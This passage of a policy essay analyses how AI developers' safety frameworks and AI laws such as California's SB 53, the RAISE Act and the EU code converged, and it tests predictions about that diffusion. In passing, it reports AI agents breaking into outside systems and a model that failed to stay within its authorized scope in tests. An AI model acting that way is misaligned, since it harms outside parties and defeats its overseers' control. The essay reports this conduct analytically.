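| EU code of practice | In use, backed by fines since August 2026 | Required, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Optional, but a developer must disclose whether it used any |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same, after legislators removed a requirement |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Required |

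SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing roughly this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that the strictest bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

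California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined contains that rule.

CSIS argues that laws and company practice developed together because many of the same people worked on both, not that lawmakers simply copied the companies or that American states copied Europe. For instance, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led part of the work on the European code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the code and the California report that preceded SB 53, and was one of the researchers who scored the White House commitments. These overlapping roles are an example of normative pressure spreading through professional networks, in this case between governments as well as companies.

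Arbitrary details that recur from one text to the next support that account. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that threshold rather than at half or twice that number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill all use the same number. Several state laws and bills also define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

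The laws add requirements that the early frameworks lacked or left vague, including deadlines for reporting incidents. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Independent evaluation has been the hardest requirement to pass. Legislators removed it from drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and only Illinois kept it.

SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. A framework can therefore become binding, as Twitter's privacy policy did. But the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation, and violations are very hard to prove when a framework uses words like "may".

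### Promises weakened and promises matched

Some developers had started to use vaguer wording before SB 53 became law. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI said that it would have outsiders test its safeguards and would notify law enforcement immediately in some cases. Stelling and colleagues found that the August version dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that xAI "may" notify law enforcement. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, no longer named the committees that review the company's decisions. It also dropped a concrete threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which had given a doubling of the usual pace as an example. Neither company explained these changes clearly. They may have strengthened their internal practice while simplifying the public text, but outsiders can't tell.

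The new version of Google DeepMind's framework also let the company consider how much risk its model would add to that from models competitors had already released. Meta's framework had a similar clause from the start, and Anthropic's allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without similar protections. Each clause is reasonable by itself, since holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But together they allow lower standards to spread, because when one developer lowers its standard, the others can say that their own models now add less risk and lower theirs too.

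In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed its promise to pause development unilaterally if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic published long explanations for the change. In a revised version of their paper, Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

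Developers' next actions fit badly with the idea that pledges control conduct. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it shelved a model planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses came half a year after the industry's best-known pause pledge had disappeared, during a period when both companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems. The simplest explanation is that the companies were reacting to a similar threat.

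That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together and committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This is the clearest case of one developer publicly copying a rival's safety promise. OpenAI may have been responding to mimetic pressure, or it may not have wanted customers and legislators to see Anthropic as the only responsible company. The promise will be easy to keep until evaluators ask to see something that could embarrass the company.

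On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, but most of the signatories' frameworks had lacked at least one of these measures. On internal audit, Stelling and colleagues had scored Anthropic at 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI at 10%, and the other three at zero. If the signatories appoint real auditors, the accord will have changed more than the Seoul pledge did. Because the companies all signed on the same day, the date doesn't show who influenced whom, as with the browser makers' joint announcement in 2018.

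Government testing of models before release has spread more gradually. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the US government's AI institute access to their models. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements with the institute by mid-2026. These three signed after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could find software flaws by itself. The White House had also considered making testing compulsory before they signed, but the order it issued in June left testing voluntary.

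### The seven predictions

The evidence supports the prediction that safety frameworks would converge quickly. Two years after Anthropic published its framework, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had one, and the later frameworks contained most of the parts the first three shared. The main rival explanation is that the companies were all responding to the same request in one government-backed text. DiMaggio and Powell's theory can treat that as informal coercive pressure, but the structure of the field had suggested that developers would converge mostly by copying one another. The cluster of frameworks published in February 2025 suggests that governments mattered more than this analysis allowed.

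The evidence weakly supports the prediction that companies converge slowly on practices that are costly and invisible to outsiders. Companies could show less evidence of protecting model weights than of meeting any of their other White House commitments, although almost every framework promises this protection. Secrecy is a serious alternative explanation, because outsiders cannot distinguish slow adoption from discreet adoption. An auditor with access to several developers could settle the question without publishing details that would help someone steal the weights.

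The evidence partly supports the prediction that laws copy early movers and extend their practice to laggards. SB 53 and the European code both require a safety framework, a type of document that a few developers had invented voluntarily. CSIS offers a rival explanation, that the same experts shaped both the laws and the developers' frameworks.

Most of the six companies that ignored the Seoul deadline are probably too small to fall under California's SB 53, which requires a safety framework only from developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. CSIS found in May 2026 that only xAI and OpenAI clearly had such models, although it relied on outside estimates and developers seldom publish their training compute. The European rules also cover some smaller developers, including Mistral.

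Whether late adopters adopt safety practices more symbolically is untested. Wang and colleagues gave an average score of 69% to the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and 45% to the eight that signed that September. This gap is not good evidence about late adoption, because the second group signed only about two months after the first and had almost as much time to act before being scored.

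But the July group consisted of Inflection and six companies that later became members of the Frontier Model Forum. Inflection scored 37%, below the average of the September group, even though it signed on the first day. One company is weak evidence, especially one that lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024. Still, its score fits the rival explanation that large developers of advanced models keep more of these promises, whenever they sign. The September group also signed only two months after the July group, which is a very short delay to count as late. A proper test would compare how well the February 2025 group follows its frameworks with how well the first three followed theirs when those frameworks were equally old.

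The prediction that others follow when a leading developer weakens a pledge will remain untested until February 2028, two years after Anthropic's change. The order of events so far counts against it. Google DeepMind and xAI had loosened their frameworks months earlier, so Anthropic looks more like a follower on pause commitments. Few competitors had an equally firm pledge left to drop. Competition explains Anthropic's change better than copying does, because Anthropic tied its new policy to whether it was ahead of competitors.

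Nobody seems to have matched developers' hiring to changes in their frameworks, so the idea that staff carry practices from one developer to another is also untested. Unusual provisions would make a test feasible. Anthropic, for example, promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly, a promise that Stelling and colleagues found in no other framework. A researcher could record which developers hire from Anthropic's safety team and whether they add the provision sooner than the rest. As with security officers who change jobs, the rival explanation is that the new employer had already decided to change. The prediction may also have been too narrow, since the idea of a framework came from METR, an outside evaluator whose founder had previously worked at OpenAI.

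Finally, the evidence partly supports the prediction that developers answering to other governments or audiences converge less. Nine of the eleven American signatories of the Seoul commitments published a framework, but none of the three Chinese signatories did. If nationality made no difference, the chance of all three Chinese companies being among the five of these 14 signatories without a framework would be under 3%. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, but both joined a separate set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024, which include testing and transparency but not publishing a framework of this kind.

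This supports the prediction about who publishes frameworks, but not the prediction that they will resemble each other, because these companies have published none to compare. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, did publish one in 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. It covers many of the same dangers as the American frameworks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which suggests that the ideas spread between the United States and China more easily than the practice of companies publishing them.

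Distance from the frontier is a rival explanation. The Chinese signatories, Mistral and Inflection all published nothing, and all had weaker models than the leading American developers in early 2025. A company that doesn't expect to build a dangerous model soon has less reason to say what it would do with one.

The case of G42 suggests that dependence on the United States can matter more than a company's nationality. G42's framework contains all nine of METR's elements, while those of two other non-American companies, Naver and Cohere, contain five and four respectively. G42 answers to the government in Abu Dhabi, but it needs American permission to buy the best chips. Microsoft also invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, under an agreement that included security assurances to both the American and Emirati governments.
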